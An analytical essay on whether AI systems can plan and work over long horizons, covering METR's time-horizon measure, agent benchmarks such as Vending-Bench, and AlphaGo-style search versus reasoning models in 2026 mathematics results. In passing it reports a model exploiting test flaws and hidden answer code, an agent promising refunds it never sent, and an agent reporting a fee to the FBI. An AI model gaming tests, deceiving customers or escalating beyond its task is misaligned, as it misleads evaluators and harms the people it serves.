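A slightly inconsistent system can do short jobs well because it has few chances to make a mistake, but a job that lasts months gives it thousands. Long jobs are also hard for reasons other than inconsistency. To open a shop in another city, for example, a firm has to work out the steps, carry them out, and change them if the landlord pulls out in the fourth month. Hassabis could have meant any of these abilities when he said that AI systems can't plan over years, and researchers have tested some of them much better than others.

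Making a plan is easier to test than carrying one out or revising one. Corrêa and colleagues set problems in which a model only had to write out a complete solution, without dealing with any surprises. An experimenter can test only how well a model carries out a plan by supplying the steps and counting how many it completes. Revising a plan is harder to test because something has to change or turn out differently than expected along the way. ARC-AGI-3 makes players drop wrong guesses about a game, but its games are short and their rules never change.

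METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of performance on long tasks, tests all three abilities together, because an agent has to decide what to do, do it, and respond when its program breaks. But the goal stays fixed during each task, and the score doesn't show whether an agent failed because it made a bad plan or lost track of a good one.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, and METR has since added more tasks. Most involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the result. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts,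 so a task that took one person two hours and another eight counts as four hours. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses estimates.

An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

P = 1/[1 + (t/h)ᵇ],

where P is the chance of success, t is the time people need, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%. For a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and b = 1, the 80% horizon is 10 hours. The 99% horizon would be only 24 minutes, and for a company that can't check the work, that may be the most relevant of the three. METR doesn't report it, because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could spoil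 the result.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do, though people often misread it as the length of time an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Their chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

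METR also times people who are new to each task, like contractors in their first week. Somebody who already knew the code would often need less time, so a 40-hour horizon doesn't amount to a week of an experienced employee's work. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests did.

### The latest figures and their uncertainty

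In March 2025 the leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) predicted that if this trend continued for another two to four years, general-purpose agents could do many week-long tasks.

For software, at least, it took less than two years. METR published new figures on 20 November 2026, after adding much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The two reports are consistent, since growth from 50 minutes to 40 hours is a factor of 48, or 5.6 doublings, which over 20 months is one doubling every 3.6 months.

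Even people close to the measurements expected slower progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year and gave a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. By March, she had concluded that her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

The length of the horizon is very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because the model solved most of the tasks METR had. When an agent rarely fails, the fitted curve of its success rate hardly drops within the range of task lengths, so the estimate of where it reaches 50% depends on a few very long tasks.

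METR warns that the Time Horizon 1.1 task set, which it used until November, gives unreliable measurements above 16 hours. When METR (2026) introduced the set in January, it had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks. Small choices in the analysis therefore began to have large effects. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one statistical mistake had shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier models.

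Cheating also makes horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with that setup. In one task, it found hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the runs in which it cheated. A model that gets the right result by cheating has, in a sense, planned well, but it hasn't done the work the horizon is meant to measure.

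The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for people who had tried a task and failed. In every version of the analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times were consistently too long or too short. METR may also have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, a possible bias that remains untested. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the real growth would be faster than the chart shows.

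METR's own estimates of the doubling time varied more. With the original tasks, METR estimated 165 days for models since 2023, with a confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. With the enlarged set in January, the estimate was 131 days, and the November figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questions whether multiplying a task's length by the same factor always adds the same difficulty. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. A model's time horizon could therefore grow from 3 to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but it can't explain the growth since March 2025, which began above that range.

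### How errors accumulate

Suppose a job has 100 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole job succeeds 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time.

Critics of language models, LeCun among them, have used this arithmetic to argue that errors will overwhelm any long task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, make the same simplifying assumptions and draw a more hopeful conclusion. If each step succeeds with probability p, the number of steps a model can complete with probability s is

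H = ln(s)/ln(p).

With s = 0.5, a model that is 99% reliable per step can manage about 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% reliable can manage about 693. The improvement would add less than one percentage point to a single-step benchmark score, yet the model can now do jobs ten times as long. Each halving of the error rate roughly doubles that length, so horizons could keep doubling while scores on short tests barely moved.

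Sinha and colleagues then tested execution separately from planning. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned each of many five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model needed no plan and no outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, got fewer than half of its runs right after 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per step to produce that result, far more than on the first step, so the models were getting worse as they went along.

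To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors. A long history made later answers less accurate even when it contained no errors, and each increase in the share of errors reduced accuracy further. Models learn in pretraining to continue text in the same pattern, so a transcript full of mistakes probably makes another mistake more likely. Larger models showed this effect too, whereas people usually improve with practice.

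Models that reason before they answer did not show it, and they could carry out far more steps in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps when it had to answer directly, while R1, its reasoning version, got past 100. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. These models are now old, but the result helps explain why horizons grew so quickly once developers trained models to reason at length.

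The formula also assumes that no mistake can be repaired. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine in ten of those errors, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Learning to catch and fix errors can therefore help as much as making a tenth as many. In software, tests make errors fairly easy to catch. Recovery is harder when an agent has already paid the wrong supplier or can't tell that anything is wrong.

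METR's results for GPT-5 show another limit of the arithmetic. If failures came only from independent slips, tasks of the same length would have similar success rates, but GPT-5 always passed some and always failed others. Many long tasks must therefore contain an obstacle that the model can't get past just by making fewer slips per step.

### Running a shop and building a compiler

Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs published in 2025, tests whether an agent can keep a simple business going. The agent starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine. It emails suppliers, stocks the machine, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. No single decision is difficult, but a run uses more than 20 million tokens, so the agent has to rely on notes and files for most of what happened earlier.

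Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the original experiment, with an average final net worth of about $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But Claude's worst run ended at $476, less than it had started with, and every model failed in some runs. Agents forgot orders or tried to restock from deliveries that hadn't arrived. Some then got sidetracked and rarely recovered. In one run, Claude decided that the business had closed and reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. These failures weren't clearly linked to when the context window filled up, so more memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

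In the second version, an agent runs the machine for a simulated year. Andon Labs reported average final balances of about $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6 three months later. Opus 4.6 raised its profits partly by promising customers refunds and not sending them, which would eventually drive customers away from a real business.

These results are good evidence that agents have become better at staying on task. They are weaker evidence that agents can plan over a year, because running a vending machine is much the same from month to month. An agent that handles each week sensibly will do well over the whole year without looking far ahead.

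Long software projects are less repetitive. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had sixteen copies of Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions for a chip. In nearly 2,000 sessions costing about $20,000, they wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the Linux kernel. Towards the end, though, new features and fixes often broke code that had worked before. The project also had an unusual advantage, because C compilers have had detailed specifications and large test suites for decades. These gave the agents a clear goal throughout and let them quickly test whether the latest change had helped.

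### How agents do at real work

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" and reported that it can carry out well-defined tasks assigned by the company's staff, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities and judge the results.

The success rates it published in November are lower than this description might suggest. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved checking on a training run, but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models. An employee would therefore need to consider the kind of task when deciding how much to trust the agent.

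Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such figures to criticize forecasts based on METR's chart. He compares horizons at 80% success. Extrapolating METR's results to the best models of September 2026 gives him a horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times his central estimate for real work at OpenAI, which implies about 12 minutes, and 177 times his estimate for Google, which implies about 9 minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

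Naam is right that work inside a company is better evidence of how agents perform there than a benchmark is. But the size of the gap depends heavily on his choice of an 80% success rate. Employees sometimes assign tasks that are impossible or that need information the agent can't get. If 15% of tasks are like that, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are, it has no 80% horizon, however capable it is.

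OpenAI's own numbers may reflect something similar. If failures came from independent slips at a constant rate, an agent that finishes 46% of three-hour tasks should finish 80% of tasks lasting about 50 minutes. An 80% horizon of only twelve minutes suggests that many short tasks also contain something the agent can't do, though the two figures may not cover the same mix of work. The 50% horizon seems to me the fairer comparison, and there the gap is more than tenfold, from a few hours to a working week. Some of that gap comes from the difference between the hours a newcomer would need and the hours an insider would need.

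Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how Epoch AI, the research group behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, tried a similar comparison in November, giving six models tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its index. The standard is demanding, since a report that is 90% right can still fail if a colleague has to find the 10% that is wrong. But employers apply the same standard, so it is a reasonable test of whether an AI could take over the job.

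Judgment seems to be a common weakness. The November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, included open-ended tasks as well as long ones. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while those of a year earlier were clearly below it.

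METR had already begun to rely less on a single number. In its September evaluation of Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks to study long, difficult work. One was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another used a collection of conceptual arguments. Such tests can show in detail where a model goes wrong, but five tasks are too few to establish a trend.

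### When the trend would reach a working year

A working year is about 2,000 hours. Starting from 40 hours, the horizon would have to grow 50-fold, or about 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months each, these would take about 20 months, so the trend would reach a working year around July 2028. The horizon grew by almost the same factor between March 2025 and November 2026.

Other starting points and doubling times give later dates. All of the calculations in the table start from METR's update in November 2026.

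| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Date for 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours at 50% success (METR's tasks) | 3.6 months | 5.6 | July 2028 |
| 40 hours at 50% success (METR's tasks) | 7 months | 5.6 | March 2030 |
| 3 hours at about 50% success (OpenAI's research tasks) | 3.6 months | 9.4 | September 2029 |
| 12 minutes at 80% success (implied by Naam's ratio) | 3.6 months | 13.3 | November 2030 |

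An error in the starting point changes the date little. If METR's horizons are off by a factor of 2.3, the date moves by 1.2 doublings, or just over four months. Even the gap between METR's tasks and OpenAI's research tasks moves it by only about fourteen months. But the last two rows assume that success at real work grows as fast as success on METR's tasks, which Naam's comparison of June and October contradicts. If he is right that it grows more slowly, those dates are too early.

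On the date in the first row, a model would still fail half of all year-long tasks. Even to succeed at the other half, it would have to become much more reliable. If the risk of a fatal mistake is constant, a model with a 50% chance of finishing 40 hours of work has a 1.7% risk per hour. To have the same chance of finishing 2,000 hours, it would need to cut that risk to 0.035% per hour.

### What changes over a year

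The trend so far comes from tasks that developers can train their models on. If a task takes a person a few hours and has tests to score it, a developer can collect thousands of results in a week. A year-long project gives a result only at the end, and running many copies at once doesn't make it arrive sooner.

A late result is also hard to learn from. If a project fails after 10,000 decisions, the score doesn't show which of them were bad. Sutton's temporal-difference method can pass credit back from later situations to earlier ones, but its discount factor γ shrinks distant rewards. With γ = 0.999, a reward 10,000 steps ahead counts for about 0.005% of its value. A developer can set γ closer to 1, but then each decision also gets credit or blame for all the chance events between it and the reward.

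Simulations would provide faster feedback, as Vending-Bench does when it runs through a year of sales. But they include only the surprises their designers thought of, and an agent may learn to exploit the simulation, much as GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in METR's tests. Developers may not need year-long training if skill at shorter work carries over to longer work, as Amodei expects. The improvement at designing tests is some evidence for this, but nobody has yet measured how far the skill carries over.

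Measuring a one-year horizon would also be difficult. METR would have to pay for 60,000 hours of skilled work to time three people on each of ten year-long tasks. If the horizon kept doubling at its present rate, it would grow tenfold before anyone finished.

The goals of a long project can also change. METR's tasks have a clear goal that stays valid to the end, which is reasonable for a week of programming. Over a year, a competitor may release the same product, or the client may want something else. If there is a 10% chance each month that something makes the original plan obsolete, the plan has a 28% chance of lasting the year. A person running the project would spend much of that year deciding what to keep. To do that well, an agent needs to remember why it made each choice, and Patel found that Claude Code's summaries left those reasons out.

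### Whether a year's work needs a year-long plan

Much long work consists of short jobs. METR doesn't count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. A year of payroll is also a series of shorter jobs. An agent that can reliably do one month's payroll and leave good notes for the next can do twelve, so the gap in long-term planning that Hassabis describes would hardly affect it.

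Larger projects can sometimes be divided in the same way. Suppose a manager splits 2,000 hours of work into fifty pieces of 40 hours, and an agent has a 50% chance of completing each one. The chance that all fifty succeed at the first attempt is less than one in a thousand trillion. But if somebody can tell whether each piece is right, the agent can retry the ones that fail, and it will need about 100 attempts on average, twice as many as if every piece had succeeded the first time. This is roughly how Carlini's agents built a compiler that none of them could have written in one session.

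The calculation assumes that a second attempt has the same chance of success as the first. If the model can't do a third of the pieces, as was the case for GPT-5 at its own horizon, about seventeen of the fifty will fail every time, and somebody has to do them or divide them differently. Somebody also has to choose the pieces so that they fit together when finished. At OpenAI, people still decide which research to pursue.

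Some work cannot be divided into pieces at the start. In a drug programme, for example, the result of one trial determines whether the next should happen and what it should test. A team may also have to accept a worse result this year to have a chance of success three years later, such as by spending months on a better way to measure the disease. An agent that only completes the next well-defined piece would have no reason to do that.

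## The roadmap: AlphaGo's planning on top of foundation models

Strong Go players often give up stones for a position that helps them a hundred moves later. AlphaGo could play this way in 2016. Hassabis's roadmap assumes that methods like AlphaGo's will also work outside games if a foundation model supplies the background knowledge.

Go was a hard test because nobody could write rules for judging a position. A chess program can start by counting pieces, since a queen is worth more than a pawn. Hassabis explains in McDowell's transcript that every Go stone is worth the same and that even top players rely on patterns and intuition, so hand-written rules with brute-force search had never worked. A player also has about 250 legal moves on a typical turn, which gives roughly 10²⁴ ways to play the next ten moves, so AlphaGo needed good guesses about which few to examine.

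### How AlphaGo chose a move

The guesses came from two neural networks. The policy network gave each legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, and it learned to predict the human's move correctly 57% of the time. The value network estimated who would win from a given position, and DeepMind trained it on games AlphaGo played against itself.

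Tree search combined the two. Starting from the real position, the program followed a possible line of play, choosing at each turn the move with the highest score:

Q + cP√N/(1 + n).

Q is the average result so far of the lines through this move, where 0 is a certain loss and 1 a certain win. P is the policy network's probability for the move. N is the number of lines already searched from this position, and n is the number of those that began with this move. The constant c sets how strongly the search favours moves it has tried less often.

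Suppose c = 1 and the search has tried 100 lines from a position with three possible moves.

| Move | Q | P | n | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.6 | 80 | 0.50 + 0.6 × 10/81 = 0.574 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.3 | 15 | 0.45 + 0.3 × 10/16 = 0.638 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.40 + 0.1 × 10/6 = 0.567 |

The search explores B next. A has a better average, but the search has tried B only 15 times and the policy network rates it fairly highly.

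When the line reaches a position new to the search, the value network evaluates it. AlphaGo averaged this evaluation with the result of a quick play-out to the end of the game. The program then updates Q and n for every move along the line. B's bonus shrinks with each attempt, so if its average stays at 0.45, the search goes back to A after nine more attempts. After many thousands of lines, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

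A search like this depends on the policy network's proposals. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one, losing the fourth after Lee played a move to which it had given a probability of about 1 in 10,000. With c = 1, such a move gets a bonus of only 0.01 even after 10,000 lines (0.0001 × 100), so the search would probably barely explore it. A planner on top of a foundation model would have the same weakness wherever the model gave a good option a low probability.

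### What AlphaZero and MuZero changed

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, used no human games. Its network started with random weights and learned from its own searches. In the example above, the network gave the three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, but the search divided its attempts 80, 15 and 5. Training moves the network's probabilities towards the search's division. It also moves the network's forecast of the winner towards the actual result. Apart from a small term that keeps the weights from growing, the loss is

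(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

where z is the result of the game, v is the forecast, π is a move's share of the search and p is the network's probability for it. A better network makes the next search better, and that search then provides better targets for the network. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to none.

AlphaGo Zero still relied heavily on search during play. A larger version of the program had an Elo rating of 5,185, while its network playing without search had a rating of 3,055. Elo predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, and a gap this size means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

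AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. In chess it examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional program. It still won 155 of their 1,000 games and lost six, because it was better at choosing which positions to examine.

All these programs needed the exact rules to work out what each move would lead to. MuZero, from 2019, learned a model to use in place of the rules. One network turns what the program observes into an internal state, another predicts the next state and reward for each possible action, and a third supplies the policy and value for the search. The internal states only have to be good enough to predict rewards, values and sensible moves, not how the next screen will look. LeCun later proposed a similar idea, predicting in a compressed representation.

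MuZero matched AlphaZero at the board games and set a record for average performance on 57 Atari games. But its best Atari results took 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second.

### What Go provides and ordinary life doesn't

The roadmap gives each part of AlphaGo a counterpart.

| Job | In the AlphaGo family | On the roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing options | policy network | foundation model |
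| Predicting what follows | rules of the game, or MuZero's learned model | the foundation model's knowledge, or a separate world model |
| Judging a situation | value network | a judge that reinforcement learning trains |
| Looking ahead | tree search | search or step-by-step reasoning |
| Getting better | games against itself | reinforcement learning on tasks with a score |

Hassabis told the Stanford audience that DeepMind's earliest agents worked similarly. Deep learning found the patterns in a domain, and reinforcement learning on top of it made decisions and planned. He thought of AlphaFold in the same way, as a system that had learned where to look among more possible protein shapes than anyone could check. So the New Delhi proposal keeps the design he has favoured since the Atari work but gives it a much broader base.

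Hassabis said he started with games because they are self-contained, have clear objectives and let a system practise many times in safety. A Go program can compute exactly what position each move produces and who won, and it can play another million games within a day. Moving beyond games is difficult because a system can lose these advantages.

A firm that plans to open a shop lacks the clear result and the million attempts that AlphaGo had. It can't repeat the negotiation with the landlord to see whether a lower offer would have worked, and even a profit after three years might be due more to a new bus stop than to the plan. A foundation model could supply sensible guesses about landlords and customers, but it couldn't make the results clear or let the firm try again.

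Engineers can get around this by choosing tasks where a computer can check the answer, generating an artificial world for the model to practise in, or training the model to judge its own reasoning, and Google DeepMind has tried all three.

### Search with an automatic check

AlphaProof is the closest to AlphaGo. It works in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. A language model proposes the next step, and a tree search decides which partial proofs to extend. Lean takes the place of the rules of Go, determining what remains to be proved after each step and whether the proof is valid.

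The search needed one important change because a Go player needs only one good move per turn, while a step in a proof can split the problem into several cases that must all be proved. A step is therefore useless if even one of its cases is false.

DeepMind reached silver standard at the 2024 Olympiad. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved, and a separate geometry program solved a fourth. But people had to translate the problems into Lean first, and AlphaProof needed up to three days for a problem, while the contestants had four and a half hours for each set of three.

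AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, searches for computer programs. Gemini models generate changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each result, and the best ones are changed further. One program it found multiplies two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method needs 64, and the best previous method that works for matrices of any size, which Volker Strassen found in 1969, needs 49. Another AlphaEvolve program schedules jobs in Google's data centres and recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

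This is good evidence that a foundation model combined with search can discover things neither would find alone, but the evidence comes from problems where an evaluator can score suggestions automatically. For example, a computer can count multiplications instantly, and Google could test a scheduling rule on records of past jobs.

At the 2025 Olympiad, Gemini Deep Think read the problems and wrote its proofs in English instead of a formal language. It finished within the contest's time limit and scored higher than AlphaProof and the geometry program had together. Google says Deep Think explores several possible solutions in parallel and combines them before it answers. In February 2026 Google DeepMind described Aletheia, an agent that uses Deep Think to write a proof, look for flaws in it and revise it. Aletheia found solutions to four open Erdős questions on its own. This method is still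 a search, but it works on whole arguments in ordinary language, and the model checks them itself.

### Practice in generated worlds

Where no checker exists, an agent could practise in a simulation, such as one made by Genie 3, which generates scenes frame by frame and takes the player's actions into account. DeepMind said in August 2025 that these scenes stayed consistent for a few minutes, though the public version allowed only one minute. According to the Indian Institute of Science, Hassabis said in Bengaluru that he expected to extend this duration over the next four to five years.

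SIMA 2, which DeepMind announced in November 2025, is an agent for such worlds. It uses a Gemini model to interpret instructions, make a plan and operate the keyboard and mouse in three-dimensional games. People completed 71% of the test tasks for the first SIMA, and the agent itself completed 31%, a rate that SIMA 2 roughly doubled. SIMA 2 could also follow instructions in Genie 3 worlds that it had never seen.

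SIMA 2 can improve without further human examples. A Gemini model sets it tasks and estimates how well it did, and its attempts become training data for the next version. This comes close to the full roadmap, because one foundation model provides the agent's knowledge, another sets the goals and scores the attempts, and a world model can provide the place to practise. However, inaccurate scores would spoil the training, and finding a campfire in a video game is little evidence that an agent could open a shop.

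Dreamer 4, another DeepMind agent from 2025, trained by reinforcement learning inside its own learned model of Minecraft. During training it never played the real game and learned only from recordings of people playing. It found a diamond, which takes around 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, in fewer than 1% of its attempts. An agent can therefore learn a long sequence of actions inside a world model, though not yet reliably.

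### Whether search needs a program of its own

The wording Panda recorded in New Delhi does not specify what kind of planning should go on top of the foundation model. It could be a separate program that stores a tree of options and scores them, as in AlphaGo. The model could also plan within its own reasoning, by trying an approach and backtracking if it fails.

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried AlphaGo's approach on a language model and reported in January 2025 that it had not worked well. DeepSeek had the model break answers into steps, searched over those steps using a value model as a guide, and trained the model on the results. A language model chooses each token from around 100,000, so ten tokens allow 10⁵⁰ continuations, vastly more than ten moves in Go. Most of these are nonsense, but many sensible ones remain. When DeepSeek limited how far each branch could grow, the search got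 stuck on mediocre answers. A good value model was also hard to train, because it is difficult to judge how promising a half-finished argument is. DeepSeek found that search could still improve answers when the model was in use, but it could not get the model to improve steadily by training on its own search results, as AlphaZero had.

Plain reinforcement learning did much better. DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote out its reasoning and received a reward when its final answer was correct, without tree search. During training, its score on the AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and it began to write longer solutions and revisit its earlier steps.

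Work on chess had already shown that a network can learn much of what search does. In 2024 DeepMind researchers trained a transformer with 270 million weights on 10 million games, using evaluations of the positions by the chess engine Stockfish. The model reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people without looking ahead. Stockfish had used search to produce the evaluations, so this is evidence that a model can play without search after learning from a program that uses it.

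OpenAI's 2025 Olympiad model is more relevant to the roadmap. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes how three people spent two months on the model, using general-purpose reinforcement learning on hard-to-verify tasks rather than formal proof tools. Scientific American reported that the model worked without the internet or mathematical software. According to The Decoder, the same reinforcement learning system helped train ChatGPT Agent and a model that came second in a programming contest after writing code for nearly ten hours. This gives some support to Amodei's view that broad training makes a separate planner unnecessary.

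### How OpenAI's models reached the 2026 proofs

Olympiad problems have known solutions, so the open problems that AI solved in 2026 are a harder test. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought that this number could grow only slightly faster than n. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for a fixed δ above zero, and the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

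The proof surprised specialists by applying advanced number theory to what looked like elementary geometry. OpenAI said that it came from a general-purpose reasoning model that nobody had "scaffolded" to search through proof strategies. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) reported results on ten more problems. Willison (2026) relays OpenAI's figure of less than $2,000 per problem at a public model's token prices, and points out that this excludes the money spent on problems the model failed to solve.

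OpenAI made a much larger effort on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether speeds in a smooth flow can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the company's agents proved that this can happen.

Staff first gave separate groups of agents different versions of the question, two of which would lead to a proof of smoothness and two to a disproof. Nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents over from other problems and gave them the new solution. Later, staff used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. A group of around 10,000 agents found the proof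 88 hours after the start, and GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to formalize and check it in Lean.

The way OpenAI allocated its agents resembles AlphaGo's formula. Effort moved towards the lines of work that were doing well, while different groups kept exploring different approaches. But people made some of the main choices, the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages about the rest, and OpenAI mentions no value network or tree-search program. The agents also weren't reasoning in isolation, since they could read a stored copy of the internet and run code.

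A rumour had also helped OpenAI, which began after hearing that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. It later traced the rumour to the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, but Scientific American reported that the Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to theirs. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, suggests that knowing a solution exists may now be enough to set off an expensive search for it. A planner with such a hint knows which problem is worth its effort, but most research projects have no such hint.

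The results that OpenAI published on 6 October needed far less organisation. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) relays that an internal model had solved or made substantial progress on 372 open problems, almost all of them with a single agent and a single prompt. The average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computation, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. One result is that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions.

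*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that three hours of Pro uses between 1 and 20 million tokens. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion tokens across 10,000 agents, or 13 million each, so a typical October result took roughly as much computation as one of those agents. Some took more. For example, OpenAI's standard procedure did not produce the 199-page proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, which gives a tighter limit on how unevenly the prime numbers can be spaced.

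The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. Leech and colleagues count 63% of those 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Only 21% are counterexamples, so the model wasn't succeeding mainly by trying many cases until one disproved a conjecture.

The local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how strongly waves can focus, came next. Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991 that waves can focus intensely only briefly, so the focusing at a typical moment is much weaker than in the worst case. Human mathematicians had proved the conjecture in two dimensions in 2019. OpenAI's model proved it in all dimensions, which also settles the Kakeya conjecture, on the size of sets that contain a line segment in every direction.

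OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced the result on 26 October. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, reports that OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day, and that the key was a newly constructed auxiliary differential equation. 杨 doesn't say how many agents took part, how long they worked or what instructions they had, so the model could have found the proof alone in one long attempt, as with most of the 6 October results, or as part of a large group.

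In December, OpenAI's models also disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the central theorem.

These results are strong evidence that a model can solve very hard problems without an AlphaGo-style search program. AlphaGo Zero alone would have suggested otherwise, because its network was no match for the full program when it played without search. The likely reason for the difference is that a reasoning model can do much of its searching in text, while a Go network playing alone has to pick a move at once. The reasoning model can try a lemma, find a gap and use what went wrong to choose another route, and reinforcement learning rewards it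 when the route works.

They are weaker evidence that search itself is unnecessary. "Pro" versions of ChatGPT use several lines of reasoning in parallel, and 10,000 agents exchanging messages are a large-scale search. Leech and colleagues note that only ten of the October results came with their prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. OpenAI could also be using search during training without describing it.

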